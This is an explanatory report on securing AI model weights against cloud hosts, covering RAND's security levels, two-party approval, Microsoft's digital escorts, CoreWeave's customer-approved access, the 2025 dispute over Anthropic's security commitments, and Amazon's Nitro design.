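# Protecting AI model weights on rented computers: two-party control, trust in cloud providers, and cryptographic alternatives

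## Why a model on a rented machine is exposed to the machine's owner

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the architecture, which specifies how the model combines those numbers, they determine the model's output for a given input. The company that trains a large model, its developer, usually wants to keep the weights secret, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's knowledge. But to run many of their most valuable models, developers put the weights on machines rented from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also build their own AI models and may therefore be competitors.

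### What a copy of the weights is worth

The US research organisation RAND argues for protecting the weights in particular in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with more than thirty security and AI experts. The weights are the product of all the expensive parts of developing a model: computing power, training data and engineering. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since succeeded by newer models. Running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), according to the same report. Someone who stole the weights would therefore avoid nearly all of the expense. They would still need the architecture, but RAND considers that harder to keep secret, because an engineer can memorise it and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the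 weights.

The size of the file is simple arithmetic: the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes that each one occupies. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the largest of them has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each:

1.6 × 10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 1.6 × 10¹² bytes = 1.6 terabytes

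At two bytes each the same model would fill 3.2 terabytes, and at half a byte 0.8. DeepSeek uses the half-byte format for a large part of the network, which pulls the true figure towards the bottom of that range. (DeepSeek publishes its weights, so it has no secret to guard here, but the size is a fair guide to what other developers are guarding.)

RAND counts the large size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, because transferring terabytes is easier to notice and block than transferring kilobytes. This helps against a thief who must get the file out through a network that the developer watches, but it helps much less against the company that owns the network. Over a link of ten gigabits per second, 1.6 terabytes takes about 21 minutes to transfer.

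Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have leaked. The file works equally well on any suitable machine, and the developer cannot find out how many further copies exist. A court may later award damages, but it cannot make the weights secret again. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on deliberately released model weights, notes that they cannot be recalled and that further training can remove the model's safeguards. Both points also apply to stolen weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

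### Why the machine needs the weights in readable form

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes three parties involved in running a model for customers. (Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.) The developer owns the weights. The user sends prompts and receives answers, and may want to keep both private. The cloud provider, or host, owns and operates the machines. Sometimes the host rents out only the infrastructure, and the developer builds its own service on top. Sometimes the host sells access to the model through its own service, as Amazon does with Bedrock and Google with Vertex AI.

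Each of the three parties has reason to distrust the others. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*, documentation from the dominant maker of AI chips, notes that the host cannot fully trust its customers either, since their software might contain malicious code. The host therefore has a legitimate reason to keep control of the layers beneath the customer's software, but that control worries the developer.

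Engineers routinely encrypt data on a disk (encryption at rest) and on its way across a network (encryption in transit). Ordinary encryption methods do not protect data while a processor is computing with it, which would require encryption in use.

A very small example shows why. Inference, the running of a trained model to produce output, consists largely of matrix multiplication, in which the machine multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose weights are 2 and −1 in the first row and 0.5 and 3 in the second. For the inputs 4 and 2 the machine computes:

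2 × 4 + (−1) × 2 = 6

0.5 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 8

Now suppose that an ordinary cipher has turned the four weights into 71, 18, 40 and 95. The same steps give 71 × 4 + 18 × 2 = 320 and 40 × 4 + 95 × 2 = 350. The decryption key can't turn these results back into 6 and 8, because an ordinary cipher doesn't preserve sums and products. The machine therefore has to decrypt the weights before multiplying. Homomorphic encryption does allow computation on encrypted numbers, but in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed.

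The plaintext, the data in its unencrypted form, also stays in memory for a long time. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that the machine usually loads the weights into the memory of its accelerators (the chips that do the arithmetic) when the service starts, and that they stay there unchanged through what may be millions of requests. This makes a finished model in service a much easier target than a model in training, whose weights change constantly and sit in a few closely managed clusters. There are also often many copies of the finished model.

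A developer that runs a model on a rented machine must trust the host. Inference needs the weights in plaintext somewhere on the machine, and the host can read them because it fully controls the machine. Whether any host has read a developer's weights, or wants to, is a separate question. This applies when the machine has no special hardware to shield its memory. According to Jain and colleagues, most inference today runs without such hardware, which they say slows responses by roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

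### Four routes to the weights

The most direct attack is physical. Someone who can open the server can attach a probe to the connection between the main processor and the accelerator, or attack the accelerator's memory. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed a neural network without loss just by observing the traffic on that connection.

The machine's owner can also reach the model through the software that runs beneath the customer's. A rented computer is often one of several virtual machines that a program called the hypervisor runs on the same hardware. Beneath the hypervisor is the firmware, the software built into the chips and circuit boards. In the threat model of *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the hardware's owner controls all of these layers and can stop, snapshot or replay a customer's virtual machine at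 will.

An attacker could get the weights through the key management service without touching the running model. This service holds the keys to the encrypted files and uses them only under set conditions, so decrypting the files requires permission rather than knowledge of the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a host running the service on its own cloud could bypass those conditions, and that an intruder in the developer's administrator account could get permission with a simple edit to the policy.

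Operators can also use the administration interface to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's machines, including their security settings. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for shielding AI workloads from the cloud they run on, assumes an administrator who keeps full privileges and can run commands inside a protected virtual machine. Such an administrator does not need to break any defenses, because the interface is designed to give this kind of access.

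### The employee, the intruder and the company

"The host" can mean three quite different adversaries, and arguments about cloud security often slide from one to another.

One threat is a single rogue employee of the cloud provider. This person has the access the job provides, but is breaking the employer's rules and has to hide from colleagues. Logs, background checks and a required second approver all help, and the cloud provider has a strong incentive to maintain them.

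An outsider who breaks into the cloud provider gains the access of every account and machine they compromise, which may be more than any one employee has. But here too, the provider is on the developer's side and will try to find and remove the intruder.

Internal controls cannot stop a cloud provider that decides, as a company, to read a customer's machine, because the provider writes those controls. Its managers can instruct one engineer to read the machine's memory and another to approve the request, and the company owns the logs of the event. Only outside pressures restrain the company, chiefly contracts, the law and the prospect of losing customers.

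*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a paper on hiding users' prompts from the cloud, assumes an "honest-but-curious" provider, which runs the service correctly because customers would leave if they detected tampering, but may look at any data it handles. It is plausible that a provider would run the service correctly, whether the data at risk is prompts or weights. But a provider can steal weights without tampering with the service, by copying a region of memory, and this may leave no trace that a customer can see. The risk of losing customers is a good reason to think that a large cloud provider would not want to be caught, which is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that the provider can't read the weights.

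Published threat models differ in how much of the provider they distrust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the shielded part of the machine, whether through a cyber attack, through an insider or because the parties do not trust one another. This assumption is prudent and covers all three adversaries. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats all software the provider controls as untrusted, but assumes that whoever holds the hardware will not physically tamper with it. A developer that adopts this second model blocks some routes of attack but relies on the host's good faith to prevent a physical one. A claim that a system is "secure against the cloud provider" therefore means little until its makers specify which adversary and which route of attack they mean.

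### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report also provides the scale that developers and their critics use to describe how well weights are protected. The report lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from password guessing to military takeover, and gives experts' estimates of how feasible each would be for attackers of increasing capability. It uses these estimates to set five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to withstand. The right-hand column gives one of the many measures RAND lists at each level.

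| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | One measure at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attempts | Physical security of a cloud provider's data centres |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | All encryption keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person for sensitive access |
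| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many state-sponsored groups | Hardware that shields the weights while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The scale includes insiders only from SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. The cloud provider appears at the lowest level, as a source of protection, because a small developer gains a good deal of security by moving into a professionally guarded data centre. The scale ranks attackers by resources and skill, so it fits poorly when a host turns against its customer. The host needs little of either, because it already has the physical and administrative access that a foreign intelligence service would have to work to get.

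The experts agreed closely about the lower levels but much less about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. In an undated talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that no laboratory states its level publicly, so this is an informed guess.

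### Where the argument can be broken

Proposals for protecting weights on rented machines address different reasons that a developer has to trust the host. Access rules, such as two-party control, which requires a second person's approval before anyone can reach the weights, remove none of these reasons but restrict who could take advantage of the exposure. Trusted hardware still holds the weights in plaintext, but in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Cryptographic methods aim to remove the need for plaintext by computing on encrypted weights, dividing them among several hosts or disguising the program that contains them. A developer with enough money can instead run the model in a facility it controls, which removes the host, but it must still guard against its own staff, its suppliers and intruders.

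## Anthropic's 2023 case for two-party control, and what the rule can stop

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, posted on 25 July 2023, argued for protecting advanced AI models with two-party control. The most secure bank vaults follow the same rule, opening only when two people use two keys.

### The proposal

Anthropic called two-party control "necessary" for securing advanced AI systems. Besides the vault, it pointed to standards for manufacturing, food safety and medical devices, and to US financial law, where review by several people is established practice. It also said that large technology companies already use the rule widely against advanced attackers and insiders, and that even a young AI company without a large budget could adopt it. These precedents are good evidence that the rule is workable but weaker evidence that it stops thieves, because a second reviewer in a factory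 mostly catches honest mistakes, which people don't try to hide.

Anthropic called two-party control necessary but did not claim it was sufficient. It wrote that the rule depends on the whole range of ordinary security practices, and that more capable models would need protection beyond its recommendations. A developer could follow the rule perfectly and still lose its weights to someone who exploits a flaw in the storage software.

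Anthropic wanted two-party control to cover every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the most capable models, which includes systems run by cloud providers. But in the design it described, an employee who needs access asks "a coworker". A coworker at the developer has a strong reason to keep the weights secret, whereas at a cloud provider both people work for the host rather than the developer.

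In the post, Anthropic also proposed that the US government require two-party control and secure software development from the AI companies and cloud providers it buys from. A 2021 executive order had led to similar security conditions in federal purchasing, and software companies invested heavily to keep their government contracts. Anthropic argued that because many leading developers rent their machines from US cloud providers, these conditions would have much the same effect as regulating the market, and could come sooner.

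According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the US standards body NIST released a draft on AI data centre security in 2026 and invited comments until 25 September. The draft is voluntary, but it could become a condition of federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. It divides responsibility among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the models' owners, with the most emphasis on the operator. A contract can require a host to adopt an approval rule, but someone outside the company still has to check that the host follows it.

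### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer wants to check whether a damaged weights file on one server is making a copy of a model produce garbled text. Under two-party control, she starts with no access to that file. The rule is built on this lack of standing access, which means that an intruder who steals her password does not also get the weights.

She files a request that names the server and gives a reason. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the system Anthropic had built by then, in which she would also have to identify herself with a physical security key. This small device makes it much harder for an intruder to file a request in her name from another computer.

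A colleague then reads the request and approves or refuses it. The software has to check that the colleague is a different person with a separate login, and that the approval applies to this request. Anthropic requires the approval at the time of the request, so a colleague cannot give approvals in advance.

After the approval, the system issues a temporary credential that specifies who may do what, on which machine and until when. The storage system or key management service checks this credential before releasing anything. The credential expires automatically, so nobody has to remember to cancel it. A log records the request, the approval and, ideally, every command the engineer runs. The log can't prevent a theft, but it makes one harder to hide, provided neither of the two people can edit it.

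The colleague approves access for a particular reason, but the credential doesn't restrict the engineer to actions that serve it. An engineer with permission to read the file for an hour can also copy it in that time, unless something else, such as a limit on outgoing data, prevents it. A narrower credential would help. To find a damaged file without reading the weights, the engineer only needs the server to compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and compare it with the fingerprint of a good copy.

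### What the software has to guarantee

The two-party rule binds people only if software enforces it on every path to the weights. Backups, forgotten copies and emergency accounts are all ways around it, and a thief needs only one. Companies keep emergency accounts because a service may fail when no approver is awake. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to be done, and most companies would have to say the same.

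The inference service also loads the weights whenever a server starts, and no colleague approves each load. An engineer who isn't allowed to read the weights but can change the service's code could add a line that sends a copy elsewhere, so the rule has to cover changes to code as well as access to files. This is why Anthropic paired two-party control in 2023 with two existing standards for secure software development, which together let a company trace a running model back to whoever built it. By 2025, Anthropic required extra reviews for some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, a cryptographic signature on each change, and a designated team for each critical part. It also used its model Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

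The approval system is itself a program that someone administers. If a single administrator can edit the list of approvers, he can create a second account, add it to the list, and use it to approve a request from his first account. The request will look normal in the log. He could also lower the number of required approvals from two to one, take what he wants, and change the setting back.

The remedy is to also require two people for any change to the approval system's code, list of approvers or logs, or to the accounts that control the machines it runs on. But the approval system depends on lower layers of software, down to the hypervisor and firmware. A developer can require two of its own staff to act together at the upper layers, but on a rented machine the host controls the lower ones.

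### How much a second person helps

A simple calculation gives an idea of the gain. Suppose that 100 employees can request access to the weights and that any of them can approve another's request. In a given year each has a probability of 0.001 of coming under an attacker's control, whether through a bribe, blackmail or a hacked account, and each case is independent of the others. (The figure is invented for illustration, as nobody publishes a real one.)

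If one person is enough to reach the weights, the attacker succeeds unless all 100 stay clean:

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.9048 ≈ 0.095

If the attacker needs two people, the cases with exactly one also become harmless. Their probability is 100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0906, so:

P(at least two) ≈ 1 − 0.9048 − 0.0906 ≈ 0.0046

The risk falls from about 9.5 per cent to about 0.46 per cent, a factor of roughly twenty. If only five of the 100 people can approve, the attacker needs one of those five plus anyone else, and the risk drops further, to about 0.046 per cent. But approvals then take longer, and the five approvers become obvious targets.

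If the cases are independent, even 0.46 per cent is too pessimistic, because two employees compromised by different attackers will not usually help each other and may never learn of each other. The serious danger is a single attacker who compromises two people at once, which the assumption of independence leaves out.

Shared causes are common in practice. A malicious software update may reach every laptop in the company, or a bribed employee may know which friend to approach next. If the calculation also includes a 1 per cent chance each year of one event that gives an attacker several accounts together, the risk is about 10.4 per cent without the rule and 1.5 per cent with it. Two-party control then cuts the risk by a factor of seven instead of twenty, and that one event accounts for more than two thirds of the remaining risk.

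Careless approval also reduces the gain. In the independent case, suppose that an honest but busy colleague approves one malicious request in ten. An attacker who controls only one employee now has a chance of success, which adds 0.0906 × 0.1 ≈ 0.009 and brings the total risk to about 1.4 per cent. If the attacker can try five colleagues in turn, and no refusal raises an alarm, the total reaches about 4.2 per cent, nearly half the risk without any rule. A refused request is therefore a valuable warning, which a company misses if it simply lets the requester ask someone else.

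Administrators are the third weakness. If three of the 100 employees can change the approval system alone, an attacker needs either one of those three or any two of the others, and the risk rises from 0.46 to about 0.74 per cent. This still assumes that attackers succeed against staff at random, but a competent attacker would identify the three administrators and target them.

The rule is strongest against a lone employee who wants to sell the weights and against an intruder with one stolen account. Anthropic claims only that its own system makes a compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights.

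### What developers and RAND have done since

Anthropic included two-party control for access to weights in its ASL-3 protections, which it activated in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's scale for matching stronger safeguards to more capable models.) The rule was one of more than 100 new security controls. Others block unapproved software on employees' devices, monitor for unusual activity and set traps for intruders. About 5 per cent of Anthropic's staff worked on security or closely related tasks at the time. Anthropic designed the controls to protect against most attackers short of targeted operations by states, but did not promise protection against insiders who can themselves request access to systems that process the weights.

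Under the same report, the companies that host Anthropic's models must also have equivalent controls, including role-based access, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval for access to model deployments. This partly provides the coverage of hosting that Anthropic called for in 2023, but none of the listed controls requires an approver from outside the host company.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes a detailed standard for the corresponding level of RAND's own scale, with 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insider threats. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to address 31 attack methods that it rates as highly feasible. It designed them so that a company could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. Two-party control is therefore a small part of what RAND thinks a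 developer needs against criminals and its own staff, even before defending against the most capable states.

Two-party approval also works better for files than for knowledge, because software can block an engineer from opening a weights file until a second person approves, but it can't control what she remembers about how the model works. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* is a separate framework for protecting the ideas behind AI models. Its third level combines controls on insiders with formal classification and compartmentalisation, so that fewer people learn a complete secret.

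### Approval within the host: Microsoft's digital escorts

A cloud provider can apply two-party control to its own employees, so that no engineer accesses a customer's machine without involving a colleague. This protects against a rogue employee if the colleague can tell a harmful action from a harmless one. Microsoft's experience with the US Defense Department suggests that this condition is easy to neglect.

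In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to stand between its foreign engineers and the government's systems. The Defense Department allows only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle its most sensitive data, but Microsoft maintains its cloud with engineers all over the world, including in China.

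An engineer in China would open a ticket for a maintenance task, and an escort in the United States would accept it. In a video call, the engineer briefly explained the job and sent the commands, which the escort then pasted into the federal cloud. Formally, this is stricter than ordinary two-party control, because the engineer never gets a credential and a second person enters every command.

But the second person often could not judge the commands. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised for an escort at a wage starting at $18 an hour. The ad required a security clearance but listed specific technical skills only as "highly preferred" or "nice to have". The contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew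 Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, agreed that an escort would have no idea if a script named "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. NIST's guidelines for maintenance work in restricted offices already required escorts to be "technically qualified" as well as cleared.

Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that escorts received specific training. It also described an internal review called "Lockbox", in which a Microsoft employee in the United States checks requests, but declined to explain how it works. Insight Global said it tests candidates' technical skills. Erickson thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and pointed out that the arrangement at least provides a recording and a witness. ProPublica found no proof that any engineer had abused the access, though an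 escort who can't recognise an attack could not report one.

The case concerns government data, and some of the evidence comes from anonymous workers. But a current escort and an engineer who helped build the system agree about the skills gap, which makes that part fairly convincing. The same problem would arise with model weights. When a server crashes, an engineer may have good reason to save its memory for analysis, and if the server runs a model, that memory can include the weights. The command looks the same whether the engineer wants to find a fault or steal the model. To tell the difference, the approver has to know what the fault requires and where the saved data goes.

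The Pentagon also knew very little about who was working on its systems. A spokesperson for the Defense Department's IT agency initially could not find anyone who had heard of digital escorts. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement, but ProPublica later obtained a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the department that mentioned neither foreign engineers nor operations in China. ProPublica reported that in August 2025 the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation. The following month, according to ProPublica, the Pentagon banned cloud suppliers from using staff based in China on its systems and required them to keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers. The Pentagon was powerful enough to impose those terms once it knew the facts, but it learned many of them from journalists.

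### Approval by the customer: CoreWeave's version

A cloud provider can also give the customer the final say over its employees' access. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, offers this through a feature called Support Access Management. In *Support Access Management*, a release note from April 2026 or earlier, CoreWeave states that its employees have no standing access to customers' systems and must request it each time. Customers who switch the feature on decide on those requests themselves. In October 2026, CoreWeave presented the feature as one of six layers in a "Zero Trust AI Framework".

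According to CoreWeave's *Support access management* documentation, a CoreWeave employee files a request, and the customer receives a notice, by default in a shared Slack channel. A designated approver on the customer's staff sees which systems the employee wants to reach, with what permissions and why. If nobody answers within two hours, the request expires and CoreWeave gets no access. If the approver agrees, access lasts eight hours by default, after which CoreWeave ends the session.

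This arrangement solves the problem of loyalty, because the approver works for the company that owns the weights. But the developer's staff know the servers less well than CoreWeave's engineers do, so an approver may find it hard to judge whether a network fault calls for the permissions in the request. For work on physical servers, CoreWeave typically asks to log in as a user with "sudo" rights, which let the employee act as the machine's administrator and, on an ordinary server, read the weights in its memory. Eight hours is also more than twenty times as long as it takes to copy a 1.6-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit link.

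Customers are under some pressure to approve requests. CoreWeave requires those who use the feature to watch their notification channel at all times, and it recommends appointing approvers in several time zones. Time it spends waiting for an answer does not count as downtime under its service guarantees, so the customer bears the consequences of a delay. A developer whose service is failing will probably approve most requests quickly, which makes the careless approvals in the earlier calculation a realistic concern.

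Logs let a customer review what happened. CoreWeave can forward a record of requests and decisions in real time, but it supplies a list of the commands its employee ran during a session only on request, within 24 hours. The list would arrive too late to stop a theft, but it could still expose a rogue employee and deter others.

For a developer that worries about individual CoreWeave employees, this is better than approval within the host. The approver has an interest in protecting the weights, unanswered requests are refused, and the customer can keep its own copy of the record of requests. However, the feature is optional, and if a developer doesn't ask for it, CoreWeave makes the decision.

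### Why approval does not bind the host itself

All of these protections depend on CoreWeave following the procedure it describes. CoreWeave sends the notice, opens the connection after the customer approves, and supplies the logs. If part of the approval system fails and CoreWeave needs immediate access, its documentation says it asks for written approval through Slack or email. This is sensible in an emergency, but it implies that CoreWeave can let its staff in while the approval software is down, and that its policy of asking first is what restrains them during that time.

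The low risk calculated for 100 employees does not apply here either. It depended on two people being unlikely to turn against the developer in the same year, but an order from the host's management can make many employees act together. Requiring a hundred approvals would protect against such an order little better than requiring two. Requiring the customer's approval would not solve the problem, because managers who intend to read a machine secretly have no reason to send the customer a request. They can have someone log in by another route, change the approval software or open the server.

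CoreWeave lets customers keep the keys to their stored data in their own systems, so a developer can refuse to unlock its weights file. But inference on an ordinary server needs the weights in plaintext, so the developer has to unlock the file to run the model. Holding the keys therefore doesn't protect the weights from the host while the model is running.

CoreWeave says that it does not build competing models and does not use customers' weights to train or improve its own. That gives it less motive to take the weights than cloud providers that sell rival models have, but it is still a statement about the company's own conduct. CoreWeave's executive vice president Chen Goldberg said that security "cannot rest on a provider's promises about its own behavior". As of October 2026, customer approval was already available, but CoreWeave still only planned to protect data in use with NVIDIA hardware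 that shields the memory of running machines, beginning with selected servers.

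## The 2025 dispute over whether cloud companies could take Claude's weights

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Anthropic's Claude in their data centres and, unlike CoreWeave, build models that compete with those of their customers. Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in November in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that any of the three could copy Claude's weights if a senior executive ordered it. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking a written promise. Two Anthropic employees replied in the comments. Participants in the discussion that followed often did not distinguish between what Anthropic had promised, what a host can do, and what a host is likely to do.

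### Habryka's argument

The promise comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025, a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. Anthropic listed the attackers it had in mind, and corporate espionage teams were among them. In numbered form, Habryka's argument runs:

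1. Anthropic promised to protect the weights of its ASL-3 models against corporate espionage teams, and it made no exception for the teams of its own hosts.
2. Those weights sit in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
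5. Therefore Anthropic was probably not keeping its promise.

The conclusion holds even if no host wants the weights, because a company breaks its promise to withstand a certain attacker if that attacker would succeed, whether or not he tries.

Habryka did not claim inside knowledge of Anthropic's contracts. He inferred the second step from the large number of regions where the cloud companies offered Claude, which suggested ordinary data centres rather than the specially guarded sites they run for governments. For the third step, he thought Anthropic probably had neither cameras in its hosts' buildings nor entry records that the hosts could not alter. Even with cameras, Anthropic would have little means of noticing if a host sent a new copy of the model to a machine elsewhere. For the fourth, he relied on how hard it is to protect a computer's memory from someone who holds the computer.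 He also relied on the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic about inference that the host cannot read, since most of its recommendations were not yet standard practice.

### Did Anthropic promise protection from its hosts?

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied to Habryka's post that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to all cloud deployments and had made no exceptions. This is compatible with Habryka's argument, because a standard can apply to every deployment and still not cover theft by the host. Habryka therefore asked whether Clinton was confident that no host could extract the weights, even with the backing of its top executives. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 revision dealt with the concern, and he made other remarks off the record. Clinton had already said that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

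Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote more directly that the threat was out of scope, and he too pointed to the May revision. Before the revision, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it committed to defend against. The revision excluded all "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined as insiders who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision to a footnote. Anthropic made the change in the same month it first activated ASL-3.

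Much of the dispute depended on whether an executive at Amazon counts as an "insider" in Anthropic's sense. Karnofsky thought so. He cited the definition used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which he thought supported a broad reading. He also argued that people with authorised access form a natural category, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work, and a company has its own motives for keeping the group small and vetted. Habryka answered that he had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and that nobody outside Anthropic read the word this way. He said Karnofsky's reading would let Anthropic send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive without breaching its policy. Another commenter searched for "insider" in RAND's 2024 report on model weights and found that it almost always meant employees, although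 one passage gives employees only as an example.

The policy's wording mostly supports Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached its footnote on insiders to the phrase "internal employees", and its changelog justified the new exclusion by saying that relatively few employees would be capable of stealing a model. That would be an odd way to describe the staff of three other companies. But the policy defines a sophisticated insider by their access to systems, not by who employs them, and a manager of an Amazon data centre plainly has some kind of access to the systems inside it.

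The broad reading also covers many more people. Habryka put the number at 2,000 to 3,000, whereas he and the people he consulted had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not believe thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He explained that he had been thinking only of people with that authorisation, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the policy referred to access to systems instead.

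This clarification weakened Karnofsky's case. A data-centre executive who isn't authorised to handle the weights is not a sophisticated insider on his own understanding, so the exclusion doesn't apply, and a theft on the executive's orders again looks like the work of a corporate espionage team. Habryka immediately drew that conclusion. Karnofsky's remaining defence was a guess that people who can log in to the same machines without authorisation would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, though he said he was not personally confident of this.

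Anthropic's two defenders relied on its exclusion of insiders, but another exclusion might have provided a stronger defence. Anthropic did not promise to withstand roughly ten non-state actors with the resources of a state and the ability to build new attacks from undiscovered software flaws. Habryka rejected this defence because the theft he described would not require such flaws, and because he thought a list that included Amazon and Google would soon exceed ten. Neither reason is very strong. The exclusion covers groups based on their capabilities, whatever method they use, and the three big cloud companies are plausibly among the ten private organisations best able to find such flaws.

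Habryka's first step also doesn't fully support his conclusion. Anthropic promised high protection against *most* attackers, which he restates as a promise to be robust against corporate espionage teams, including the three with the best access. A developer could stop nearly every such team and still fail against those three. Habryka would presumably reply that these are the teams that matter, since, as he pointed out elsewhere, a carmaker has little use for Claude's weights and a company that trains its own models has a great deal. That is a fair complaint about how useful the promise was, but it doesn't quite show that Anthropic broke it.

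The exchange does show that an ordinary reader of the 2025 policy would not have guessed that it excluded hosts. Karnofsky partly conceded this, saying he would push for the next version to be clarified or revised. He also gave a sensible reason for the exclusion, which was that at this level of capability he was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and a copy of Claude in the hands of Amazon's management would not appreciably add to that danger. Habryka agreed that leaving out the major US competitors could be a good decision, provided Anthropic said so in the policy. He suggested an explicit exception for large compute providers or, failing that, a word other than "insider", or at least a definition of it. He wanted to know whether the policy meant anything, and said he did not particularly care about Anthropic's security commitments as such or know whether good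 security at Anthropic was good for the world.

### What the 2026 policy promises instead

Anthropic adopted none of these three fixes and instead replaced the whole policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Karnofsky led the work, and the main justification was that a developer that slowed down alone to meet strict safety requirements would leave the field to less careful companies. GovAI does not list the dispute over cloud hosts among the reasons for the change.

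Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) contains no list of attackers that the company commits to withstanding, and it does not mention cloud hosts. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, but it designed those without promising to stop insiders who can request access to the weights. The new policy therefore leaves the earlier uncertainty about cloud hosts unresolved.

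The recommendations are more demanding. Anthropic thinks a developer of models that could automate the work of large research teams would probably need security at about RAND's SL4, enough to resist the strongest attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all joined such a regime, a developer would not have to treat them as threats and could follow the recommendation while leaving its weights readable to all three. That may be a reasonable trade-off, but the developer would be relying on whoever supervises the regime instead of on technical protection against the cloud companies.

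Anthropic is also clearer now about who counts as an insider. It recommends that developers of such models restrict what malicious insiders can do even with the highest level of access, and it mentions employees and contractors, up to the chief executive. A technician at a hosting company might, at a stretch, count as a contractor, but Anthropic's examples are the developer's own leaders and most privileged technical staff. This is closer to Habryka's use of "insider" than to Karnofsky's.

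Habryka could not make the same accusation under the current policy, because Anthropic no longer makes the promise he accused it of breaking. Outsiders cannot tell from the policy whether Claude's weights are safe from the companies that host them.

### How Amazon keeps its own staff out

Whether a host can read the weights does not depend on what Anthropic promised. Another participant disputed the third and fourth steps of Habryka's argument, saying that physical access to a server does not by itself give someone a way to read what it holds. The participant's example, which is the best technical answer anyone gave, was Amazon's Nitro System, the combination of hardware and software that Amazon's newer cloud servers run on.

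On a conventional cloud server, a large management program runs beside the customers' virtual machines and handles their network traffic and storage. Administrators can log in to it when something goes wrong, and those with enough privileges can usually access the customers' memory too. Amazon moved this program's networking, storage and server control functions onto separate circuit boards, called Nitro Cards, which have their own processors. The cards also encrypt stored data and network traffic, and hold the keys where neither Amazon's staff nor the customers' software can read them.

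The main processor still runs a small hypervisor, which does little more than divide the processor and memory among customers. The hypervisor has no network connection of its own and no command line, so administrators cannot log in to it. Another chip on the main board stops server software from changing the firmware, and the server checks its software for Amazon's signature before running it.

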